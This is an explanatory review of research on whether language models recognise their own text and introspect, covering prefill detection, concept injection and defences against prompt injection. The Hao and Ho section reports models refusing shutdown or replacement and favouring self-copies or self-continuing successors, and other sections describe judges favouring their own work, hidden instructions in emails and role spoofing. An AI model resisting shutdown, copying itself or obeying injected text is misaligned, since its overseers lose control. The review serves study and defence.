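Surprise can also arise when text departs from what the model was about to write. G. and Lindsey wrote eight pairs of prompts, each with an open version, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". They sampled 50 answers to each open prompt. For all eight open prompts, the chat model chose its most frequent topic more often than the base model did, and named fewer different topics.

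They then started the answer to each prompt with a few words, such as "Haggis is", that the model had produced in reply to the specific prompt. These words were on-policy after the specific prompt, but after the open prompt they usually replaced the topic the model would have written about. The chat model's entropy over the next 300 or so tokens was higher after the open prompt in all eight subjects. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because the opening words narrowed an otherwise open question.

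The model had written the opening in both cases, so the difference must come from how well the words fit the conversation. But the opening could be a poor fit in wording as well as topic, since a model asked to think of a food might normally begin "One food I find fascinating is". Starting an answer with the model's favourite topic in the same abrupt style would show how much of the effect comes from the change of topic.

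### Reporting a prefill uses another route

Llama can also report whether someone has prefilled the start of its answer. G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance of this, and asked it to answer a question, analyse its answer and give a verdict. They then edited the key-value cache at the positions of the user's question, replacing the entries for the open prompt with those for the specific prompt.

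This edit could produce errors in both directions. When Llama had freely chosen another food, inserting the entries for the haggis prompt made it report a prefill that had never happened. This worked at some point in the response for each of the eight subjects. When the researchers had prefilled the answer with haggis, the same edit made Llama deny it. In the five subjects they tested, the probability of reporting a prefill was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the edit. It fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

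The edit still worked when it was applied after the answer was complete, just before Llama began its analysis, so Llama seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. The part of the edit along the surprise and entropy directions did not change the verdict on its own, while the part perpendicular to them reproduced the full effect. At least in Llama, then, the explicit report does not depend on the surprise signal that adjusts the model's certainty.

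G. and Lindsey interpret the edited cache entries as holding Llama's intention to write about a particular topic, but those entries also hold the question. An outside reader who saw "Describe haggis" followed by an essay on apples would suspect tampering too, without knowing anything about the writer's intentions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests for intentions more directly, in Claude models.

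Newer commercial models show a similar split in their behaviour. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that a style mismatch mainly affected whether a model flagged a prefill as foreign, while a mismatch with the model's preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Models often returned to their usual answer without flagging the prefill.

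### Is familiarity enough?

A model can produce the main result without a concept of itself. Post-training makes its predictions confident on a certain kind of text, and its own replies are the most typical examples of that kind. Their low surprise keeps the entropy of its predictions low. This explains why the base model lacks the effect and why the header matters so much after supervised fine-tuning, which builds confidence mainly for text under that header.

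Models that grade text often favour their own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the verdicts of six open models with those of people. Most of the models favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text they found predictable, more strongly than people did. Four of the six showed no clear preference for their own text over equally predictable text from another source.

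In newer models, recognition may also contribute to self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares how often judges wrongly passed their own failed work with how often they passed unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, where unit tests determine what is correct, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. Shared mistakes could explain some of this, because a model that gets a problem wrong is likely to accept the same wrong answer when grading. The paper also reports a link between the bias and a judge's ability to identify its own output, though familiarity could explain both.

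Familiarity explains one of G. and Lindsey's findings less well. They gave Llama conversations in the same format, with assistant turns written either by Llama or by a small Qwen model. The directions that represented surprise and entropy in Llama's own text were nearly perpendicular to those in Qwen's text. If Llama represented only how familiar a text is, its own text should fall at the low-surprise end of the same scale. Llama may represent its own text separately, or it may react to some other difference between a large model's writing and a small one's. Comparing two authors other than Llama would help settle this.

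Familiarity is still the best explanation for most of the entropy effect. A stricter test would compare the model's own text with other text that is equally predictable to it and check whether entropy still differed. A difference still wouldn't show that the model interprets its own words correctly. It is reasonable for a model to predict its own next words with high confidence, but it would be a mistake for it to treat its own guess as evidence that the guess is true.

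### Earlier tests of self-recognition

Before 2026, researchers mostly asked models directly whether they had written a text, and the results conflicted. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that some models could tell their own writing from that of people and other models. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability to do this, because models chose the answer they rated best. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues asked ten models to pick a text's author from a list of the ten. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. On longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

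*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) studied whether Llama3-8b-Instruct can recognize its own writing. When shown one text at a time, the model distinguished its own writing from human writing in three of four datasets, with accuracies between 57% and 66%, while its base version performed at chance. When shown pairs of texts trimmed to equal length, it could barely distinguish its writing from that of other chat models. Its answers correlated only weakly with perplexity (at most 0.16). The researchers also found an internal direction that they could use to make the model claim or deny having written nearly any text.

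This seems to contradict Wataoka and colleagues, but G. and Lindsey's two routes may explain the difference. A model's preference for its own text could depend on how surprising the text is to the model, while its explicit claims of authorship depend on other information.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the earlier disagreement to differences between the tests. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and their accuracy varied between subjects such as coding and summarising. They also tended to claim whichever text seemed better as their own. The gap in public ratings between the model being tested and the model that wrote the other text explained about a quarter to a third of the variation in accuracy. Strong models therefore looked good at recognising their own text partly because the other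 text came from a weaker model. When both texts were in a user message and came from equally rated models, estimated accuracy was still above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations.

The same researchers trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's text as its own. When it then acted as a judge, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average. A model can therefore learn to treat any recognisable style as its own.

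### The simulator view

One influential view holds that a language model has no self to recognise. Janus (2022) described language models as simulators, which can continue text in the manner of any character in their training data without being that character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop this view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They argue that a chatbot role-plays a helpful assistant, that the underlying simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, and that there is no true voice behind the characters.

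When a chatbot "thinks of" an object in a game of twenty questions, it keeps its answers consistent with the earlier ones but does not commit to an object, so many remain possible. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different one that fits the earlier answers equally well.

G. and Lindsey propose that post-training moves a model from simulation towards "enaction", in which it treats the assistant's words as its own actions. There is good evidence for a change, since base models read their own text much as they read anyone else's, while post-trained models are more certain when reading their own text and in the assistant's turn. The concentrated choice of topics also contrasts with the twenty-questions example.

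But a simulator could produce all of these results. A simulated character with a strong liking for haggis would choose it nearly every time, whether or not the model had settled on haggis in advance. A simulator trained mostly on one character would also predict that character best. Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing base models, so a difference after post-training does not contradict them. The results do show that post-training can stop a model from treating all characters equally. Whether a model is the character it predicts best depends on what one means by the self.

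### Weights, conversation or character

Three candidates for that self are the weights, the current conversation and the character the model plays. The cross-reading experiment is evidence against the self being only the current conversation. Each model read its own answers with more certainty than other models' answers, even though it had written them in a separate run and had no memory of doing so.

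To separate the effect of a model's weights from that of the character it plays, G. and Lindsey told all five models to write and read as a pirate, then as a scientist. Each model again had its lowest entropy on its own text, so the effect isn't limited to the assistant character. They then gave Llama eight characters and had it read text it had written as the same character or a different one. Entropy was lowest when Llama wrote and read as the default assistant, slightly higher when it did both as another character, and higher still when the two characters differed. Text from other models also raised entropy, by an amount that depended on the model.

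Both the weights and the character therefore matter, but neither sets a sharp boundary. The assistant's advantage is consistent with a familiarity effect, since post-training gives that character by far the most practice.

### Training a model to define "I"

The boundary may also depend on what training tells a model about itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (October 2026), Hao and Ho gave five open-weight chat models different definitions of "I". They trained separate versions of each model to identify with its weights, its running process and live context, its model family, its goal or its preferences.

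For each definition, the researchers used 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model was, what would count as the same self and when that self would end. Another AI model checked the dialogues to exclude preferences, intentions and value judgements. In some test scenarios, an operator proposed to end one of these selves, such as by deleting every copy of the weights, and left the decision to the model. Other scenarios described an exact copy of the current deployment, running separately.

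| What "I" means | Refuses to end it, before training | Refuses to end it, after training | Calls an exact copy "me" | Accepts replacement by an exact copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | 29% | 62% | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | 39% | 82% | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 80% | 95% | 52% |
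| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 83% | 84% | 13% |

The original models called an exact copy "me" less than 1% of the time. They accepted replacement by a copy 47% of the time and by an unrelated model 58% of the time. Models trained to identify with their weights, family, goal or preferences accepted the copy more often than the unrelated model, because each of these could survive in the copy. Models that identified with their running process usually refused both replacements, since either would end the process.

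The refusal rates in the table are averages of Hao and Ho's individual results for each model. By these averages, training raised refusals above the original model's level in only three of the five versions, although the paper claims that every version became more protective of its own self. The changes, in the table's order, are 18, 32, 43, 0 and −6 percentage points, while the paper reports increases of 45, 52, 27, 8 and 24. The paper's figures are closer to the gap between each version and those trained on the other four definitions. Training did make models protect their own "I" more than versions with a different "I" did. The averages are rough because the original gpt-oss-120b often gave no decision.

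Hao and Ho also asked whether the models would approve an extra copy of themselves that served no practical need. Average approval rose from 15% in the original models to between 42% and 53% in those trained to identify with one of the four selves that can exist in several places. Gemma's approval instead fell from 69% to 12% or less. When the models configured a successor, the originals nearly always chose one that followed the operator. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of cases.

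None of the training dialogues included instructions for the models to protect or copy themselves, so these choices must draw on something they had learned before. Human writing has many characters who resist death and accept sacrifices so that what they care about can survive. A simulator that has learned to play a character whose "I" is a set of weights could apply the same pattern to the weights. The study's evidence comes entirely from choices in hypothetical scenarios, so it cannot distinguish this explanation from a deeper change in the model.

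Gpt-oss-120b appears in both this study and Li and colleagues'. It labeled nearly all the messages in its own turn as its own, but before Hao and Ho's training it never called an exact copy of itself "me". A model can therefore reliably identify its own messages without applying "I" to every system that would write the same messages.

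## Whether a model can tell words it intended from words put in its mouth

A chat model can detect a word that someone else put in its answer in two ways. It can reread the conversation and judge that the word doesn't fit, as any outsider could, or it can compare the word with what it had been about to write. G. and Lindsey's edits to Llama's key-value cache didn't settle which happens. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes Claude, changed a model's internal state without changing the text. Claude Opus 4.1 usually disowns a word forced into its answer, but it does so less often if Lindsey has planted the matching concept in its earlier states. This is good evidence that the model checks the word against those states. The evidence is weaker for Lindsey's better-known result, that Claude can sometimes report an injected "thought".

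### Making and injecting a concept vector

To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at the last position before the reply. He then subtracted the average of the same recording for 100 other words, such as desks, gondolas and laughter:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h(\text{bread}) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h(w)$$

The subtraction removes what all these requests have in common and leaves roughly what is specific to bread. To inject the concept, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream at one layer and a chosen set of positions *i*, with strength *s*:

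$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + s\,v_{\text{bread}}$$

He recorded the vector at a position where the model is about to talk about bread, so it may encode a tendency to write about bread as well as the concept itself. That is useful for imitating an intention, but it complicates any test in which the model has to name the concept, because the injection itself makes the right word more likely.

### Asking about an injected thought

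In the first experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its "mind" and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The injection began just before the question and continued throughout the answer. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and said yes before mentioning the concept. Requiring the yes first rules out the possibility that the model inferred the injection from its own output.

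Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. With 50 trials per setting, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

The model usually failed to report weak injections, and strong ones took over its answer. With "dust" injected, it described a speck of dust as if it could see one. With "ocean" injected, it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors to get any response, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. None of the base models that Lindsey tested correctly reported injections more often than it raised false alarms, so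 the ability seems to depend on post-training.

### A "yes" that reports nothing

Injection might simply make a model less sure of every yes-or-no answer. Let *d* be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose *d* starts at −5 for the detection question and at −20 for "Is the sun the largest star in the universe?", and that injection shrinks both by 80%, to −1 and −4. The probability of "yes" rises from 0.7% to 27% on the detection question, but only from almost zero to 1.8% on the other. An experimenter would see frequent detection, very few false alarms and no general habit of saying yes, even though nothing in the model was monitoring its internal state.

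Counting answers is not enough, because an injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often than before.

*Introspection or entropy?*, a LessWrong post, measured *d* directly in 14 open-weight models. On average, injection moved answers to the detection question no further towards yes than it moved answers to factual questions, although individual models differed strongly in both directions. Confident answers of either kind became less certain. When the question named a concept, injecting that concept moved no model significantly further towards yes than injecting a different one. The post concludes that injection first makes the model less confident in answering "no" and then, because it is still active while the model writes,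 makes the injected word the most likely next word.

The full result is also hard to reproduce outside Anthropic. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* applied Lindsey's strict criteria to one of the largest open-weight models and found no successes in 400 injection trials. The model did not mention the concept after weak injections, and after strong ones it mentioned the concept in the middle of nonsense. The test covered only two concepts and used a compressed version of the model, so its negative result is weak evidence.

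### Signals that fade before the output

Switching the injection off before the question keeps it from directly producing the answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The concept could then affect the answer only through the cache.

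With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. After the researchers added a document that explained how the cache carries information forward and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

They also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64, peaked around layers 58 to 62, and dropped sharply in the last two or three. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible cause in another model, Gemma 3 27B, according to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. Some of that model's features produce "no" unless evidence of an injection suppresses them. Removing the directions associated with refusals raised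 the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

The Qwen model's internal states also revealed which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Under the most favourable prompt, the readout carried 1.66 bits of a possible 3.17, about as much as narrowing nine options down to three. It identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". General uncertainty can't explain the readout's overall success, because it wouldn't favour the injected concept's number in a shuffled list.

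But a concept can influence a later choice without the model detecting that it was injected. Identification was best under a prompt where detection was no better than chance, which suggests that the two are separate abilities. Answers to control questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, also shifted, by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with at most 39.1 for questions about the injection. In Llama-3.3-70B, the helpful document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their evidence does not establish that the model monitors its own states.

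### Telling an injection from an odd prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, meaning the model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Some earlier tests, in which models predicted labels that experimenters had derived from the models' own activations, fail this condition because a simple classifier given only the input embeddings did just as well.

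The second condition is second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation *about* another representation, such as "my normal state has been altered". A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length would detect injections reliably, but Singh and colleagues would not call it introspective.

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, since the text is the same with and without it. For the second, they point out that in Lindsey's trials "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are always true together. To separate the two claims, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected injections with few false alarms, often reported these trials as injections too. When the models were given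 a third answer option, manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

This is a rather basic failure to distinguish self from world, since the models could have found the manipulation by reading the prompt. It shows that a model can pass the original two-way test without knowing where a disturbance came from. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they had no access to the version of Claude that Lindsey tested.

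In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested several explanations that don't involve introspection. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these other factors generally undermine the case for introspection. He adds that the models most likely to have the ability can be tested internally only by their developers, so researchers with that access would have to show that their models are different. This seems right for verbal detection. Claude's record of no false alarms is impressive, but the mechanism in the shrinking-gap example can produce it too, and Lindsey's paper doesn't include the tests that would rule that out.

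### Thoughts and text at the same positions

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can distinguish an injected concept from the words it is reading. He showed the model a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly" and injected an unrelated concept at that sentence's token positions. In one run, he asked the model which word it thought about when it read the sentence, and in a separate run he asked it to repeat the sentence.

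Another model scored the first answer by picking the most closely related word from a list of ten that included the injected concept, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The second answer was correct only if the tested model copied the sentence exactly. Lindsey measured how often both answers were right. All the Claude models did well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Removing the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt substantially reduced the Opus models' performance.

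So the injection did not overwrite the text, and the model could retrieve either kind of information on request. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, since early layers hold the words themselves, later layers hold more abstract content, and different attention heads can read each. The test also did not require the model to identify which of the two came from outside. Keeping them apart doesn't require knowing their source, since a person who heard both a sentence and a separate word spoken could also report each one. Singh and colleagues' three-way test does require models to identify the source, and the open models failed it.

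A concept can also be active in a model without the model planning to write it. Lindsey asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely their activations lined up with the aquarium vector. The concept was present in all the models, and more strongly than when he told them *not* to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1 it faded to its normal level by the last layer, but in older Claude models it was still there, as it would be if they were about to write the word.

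### The forced word

The central experiment starts with the same question about which word comes to mind, but Lindsey fills in the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread". He then asks the model whether it meant to say that or it was an accident. A judge model reads the reply and records whether the model denied intending the word. Lindsey tested 50 pairs, each made up of a sentence and a forced word.

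| Concept injected | Where | Effect on Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Usually disowns the word |
| The forced word | On the sentence, before the forced word | Disowns it less often |
| A random other word | On the sentence, before the forced word | Disowns it more often than when the concept matches |
| The forced word | On the follow-up question, after the forced word | No similar reduction |

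With the matching concept in place, Opus 4.1 sometimes made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. In one case it began such an explanation, then backed away from it as bizarre. Lindsey still counted this response as accepting the word.

The text was identical in all four conditions, so the injection would have made no difference if the model had decided only by rereading the words and working out what it would have said. The answer must therefore depend on the states that the injection changed, which later positions read from the cache. The failure of the late injection supports this, because it should have worked too if representing bread during the follow-up question were enough to make the model accept the word.

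Because of its architecture, a transformer has no record of having sampled a word, so it can only check whether the word fits its earlier state. Lindsey's experiment confirms this limit, since supplying both a word and a matching state leads the model to report that it intended a word it never chose.

### How attention could make the comparison

Lindsey suggests that the check may use "concordance heads", attention heads that respond when two representations agree. The arithmetic of attention shows how this could work. Before normalisation, the score that a head at position *i* gives to an earlier position *j* is the product of a query and a key, $(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$. An injection at position *j* adds a term to it:

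$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + s\,(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K v)$$

Suppose *i* is the position of the forced word, and the head's query there encodes "bread". If *v* is the bread vector and $W_K$ maps it to a direction similar to the query's, the extra term is large. The head then attends strongly to the sentence, and later layers can use that as evidence that the word was expected. If *v* is the vector for trumpets, the extra term is close to zero. If the injection comes after the forced word, the causal mask prevents it from affecting this score.

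The same reasoning may explain why the best layer differs between tasks. For Opus 4.1, the forced-word injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network and had no such effect about two-thirds of the way through, where the other two experiments peaked. An injection changes only the input to later blocks. If the heads that compare the word with the earlier state sit between these two depths, an injection at two-thirds cannot affect them. This is a guess, because nobody has located the heads, but the difference in layers is evidence that Claude uses separate mechanisms for separate tasks rather than a single faculty for examining its states.

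### Which objections reach the forced word

In the forced-word experiment, injecting the matching concept weakened the model's denial more than injecting a random one did. A general loss of certainty does not explain this, because any concept of similar strength would then weaken the denial equally. The injection also can't be writing the answer directly, because Lindsey applied it only to the sentence and the model didn't have to name anything. A general anomaly detector doesn't explain the result either, because an injection makes the model's state more unusual and so should make the model more suspicious of the word. *Introspection or entropy?*, which is sceptical about introspection overall, accepts that some models use earlier internal states to decide whether a prefilled word was theirs.

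Singh and colleagues' second condition does apply to this experiment. A head that scores the match between a word and an earlier state needs no representation of "I intended this", so the result is not evidence of introspection in their sense. But a comparator doesn't need that representation either. The electric fish that subtracts the expected effect of its own pulse distinguishes self from world without any thoughts about its intentions, and Claude's check could do the same.

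Lindsey's controls do not rule out the possibility that the injection changed how the model read the sentence rather than what it planned to say. He injected the concept at the positions of the sentence, where the model represents what the sentence means. An intention to answer "bread" would normally form later, just before the answer. The injection may therefore have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" was a reasonable answer and the model had no reason to disown it. Lindsey confirmed that the model could still copy the sentence, but a model can copy words correctly while misrepresenting what they are about. The reasons that Opus 4.1 made up, which linked the sentence to the forced word, fit this explanation quite well. Injecting the concept only at the last position before the answer would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

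The comparison between models also needs caution because Lindsey reports, for each one, the largest reduction found across many layers and five strengths. With 50 trials per setting, some settings will look effective by chance, so the small effects in weaker models may not be real. The effect in Opus 4.1 is more convincing because it extends over a range of layers. Singh and colleagues and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether models report or identify injections, but did not repeat the forced-word test. The work closest to an independent check on an open model is therefore G. and Lindsey's study of cache edits in Llama, which shares an author with the original and has the same difficulty separating a plan from the question that prompted it.

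### Prefills without an injection

A random word is easy to spot, since "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a clock. Wang and colleagues tested subtler prefills, without any injection. They collected low-stakes questions, such as a choice between indie games and blockbusters, that a model answered the same way across all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether someone else had written any of its text.

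Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these prefills, depending on where the text was, and never flagged its own untouched text. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of text was therefore 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The wording of the question made a large difference, and under the most effective prompt the model caught 95% of the prefills in its reasoning.

These results don't show that Opus 4.5 consulted its earlier states, because detection depended mainly on style, which an outside reader could also have noticed. Some cues were even more superficial, such as hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages in a set of programming transcripts. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for its verdict, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the messages.

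A model's answer also depends on what the text describes. Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of prefilled transcripts in which an assistant had already behaved badly, but the researchers had no examples of its own bad behaviour for comparison, so it may disown bad behaviour whether or not it wrote the text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim programming work that had succeeded than work that had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" about almost all the programming transcripts, including most of the successful ones it had written itself.

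## Building the source of each token into its embedding

Chat models often judge authorship from style and stray formatting, partly because an ordinary transformer gives a word the same embedding whoever wrote it. Designers can instead make the embedding depend on the source. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives a word different embeddings in instructions and in data, and models fine-tuned with it confuse the two much less often. Some related designs have a separate label for the model's own output, but their developers have tested them as security measures, not as a way for a model to recognise its own words.

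Language models often read text that a stranger could have written, such as an email or a web page. If the stranger hides an instruction in that text, the model may obey it as though it came from the user. This security problem is called prompt injection.

### Why role headers are not enough

Chat templates already label each message, so it isn't obvious that the embeddings need to change. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that they do, because a word's embedding alone cannot reveal its source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible classifier makes errors at a rate of

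$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the vectors from the two sources have identical distributions and 1 when they never overlap. A distance of 0.9 would leave an error rate of 5%. The argument is sound for raw embeddings. In later layers, where attention has brought in information from the headers, Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the distributions overlap.

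Trained models do not reliably identify the role each token belongs to, even when the template provides that information. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) points out that templates separate messages with special tokens that nobody can type. A two-layer transformer could find any token's role by looking up the role word after the most recent special token. Yet some models were misled more by content that sounded like another role, and others mainly by imitation markers typed as plain text. Qwen3.5-27B was misled by both, and fine-tuning it against one kind of deception gave little or no protection against the other.

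An ordinary transformer can therefore track the source of each token, but in normal conversations cruder cues give the same answers, so training does little to favour the more reliable method. If each token's embedding includes its source, the model doesn't have to learn to look it up.

### Rotating the embeddings of data

In ASIDE, the surrounding software labels each piece of input as instruction or data. An email program, for example, would label the user's request as an instruction and every email as data. Instruction tokens keep their normal embeddings. For data tokens, the model splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

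$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

If a word's embedding were (3, 1), its data version would be (−1, 3). Both vectors have length √10, and they are perpendicular because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The same holds for a full embedding with thousands of numbers. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters, and the model can reuse what it learned about each word in pretraining. Learning a second embedding for every word would double the embedding table and require a lot of labelled text.

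If embeddings had only two numbers, the rotation would not identify the source, because (−1, 3) could be the normal embedding of some other word. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, and Zverev and colleagues cite evidence that they tend to occupy only part of the available space, so the rotated versions can lie largely outside that part. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe on the embeddings distinguished instructions from data with 100% accuracy.

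An earlier method, *Instructional Segment Embedding* (ISE; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), instead learns one offset vector for each source and adds it to the embedding of every token from that source. If the offset for data were (0.2, −0.5), the embedding (3, 1) would become (3.2, 0.5), and every other data token would shift by the same amount.

### The separation experiment

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The training data consisted of about 52,000 ordinary instructions with answers by GPT-4 Turbo and contained no attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with the standard design, putting special tokens around instructions and data and adding a prompt that explained which was which.

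Their main measure, the separation score, uses 9,160 pairs of an instruction and some data. The researchers insert an unrelated extra task, once in the instruction and once in the data, and check whether the model carries it out. The score is

$$\frac{\text{pairs where the model does the task in the instruction but not in the data}}{\text{pairs where the model does the task in the instruction}}$$

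If a model does 60 of 100 extra tasks when they are in the instruction, and ignores 45 of those 60 when they are in the data, its separation score is 75%. The 60% measures usefulness, because a model should carry out tasks in its instructions.

ASIDE raised the separation score of all six models over the standard design. The smallest gain was 12.3 points, in Llama 2 7B (from 68.7% to 81.0%), and the largest was 44.1 points, in Mistral 7B. ISE did not consistently raise the score. In Qwen3 8B, ISE lowered it from 45.3% to 34.7%, while ASIDE raised it to 71.4%. Wu and colleagues had reported that ISE made models more robust by up to 18.68 points on average, but they used different benchmarks.

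The effect on usefulness was mostly small. On AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-3.5's, no model's score changed by more than 2.7 points. The share of extra tasks that models carried out when given as instructions changed more, rising from 58.9% to 66.3% in Qwen3 8B but falling from 70.3% to 63.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% in Mistral. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to a brittle measure. But Mistral's gain in separation, the largest of any model, was measured on only a quarter of the pairs, so the other models' gains are better evidence.

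An intervention showed that the models use the rotation. In 1,000 examples with an extra task in the data, the researchers gave only that task's tokens their normal instruction embeddings, and the model carried out the task almost twice as often. They also found an internal direction in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to instructions. In tasks hidden in data, it was wrongly active on 39% of tokens with the standard design and 15% with ASIDE. The rotation makes each token's source easy to read, but it doesn't force the model to act on it.

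### Why the rotation lasts longer than an offset

Fine-tuning could teach a model to undo either change in its first few layers, since its pretrained weights were learned with normal embeddings. To test this, Zverev and colleagues compared each modified model's internal state at the last token with the standard model's, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. With ASIDE's rotation, the similarity started near 0, reached 0.8 at layer 8 and fell to about 0.7 by the last layer. With ISE's offset, it exceeded 0.9 at layer 9. They conclude that the model does not unlearn the rotation and that the rotation affects later layers more than the offset does.

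The probes are more direct evidence than the similarity, because a low similarity shows only that two models differ, and the difference might have nothing to do with sources. In the later layers, the probes separated instructions from data best in the ASIDE model, while their accuracy on the ISE model fell to about the same level as on the standard design.

The geometry suggests a possible reason why the rotation lasts. An offset moves every token in the same direction, so a layer can erase it by ignoring that direction. A rotation moves each token differently. For example, it shifts (3, 1) by (−4, 2), and the shift is always √2 times as long as the embedding. To undo the rotation, a layer has to turn the data vectors back while leaving the instruction vectors unchanged. Normalisation may also help the rotation last. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) points out that an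 added signal has less effect after normalisation if the token embeddings grow during fine-tuning. The angle of a rotation doesn't depend on the embedding's length.

Zverev and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B with each of eight angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees, and 90 degrees gave the highest separation score.

### Source signals at every layer and in pretraining

ASIDE and ISE supply the source only once, at the input. In four ordinary architectures, Ye and colleagues found that the influence of role tags faded as the model processed the text. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add the signal again in every block, a method they call AIR:

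$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the state of token *i* as it enters block *j*, $k_i$ is the token's source label, and $S_j$ is that block's table of learned vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B with three labels, these tables add about 0.4 million parameters, or 0.005%. Compared with delimiters and ISE, AIR reduced the success rate of attacks optimised against the model by a factor of 1.6 to 9.2. Repeating the offset at each block evidently makes it more effective, but Kariyappa and Suh did not compare AIR with ASIDE.

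Zhang and colleagues also let the source affect attention directly. Their Provenance-Aware Transformers add an offset to the embedding and then, in every layer, add a learned number *B* to each attention score:

$$\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{r_i r_j}$$

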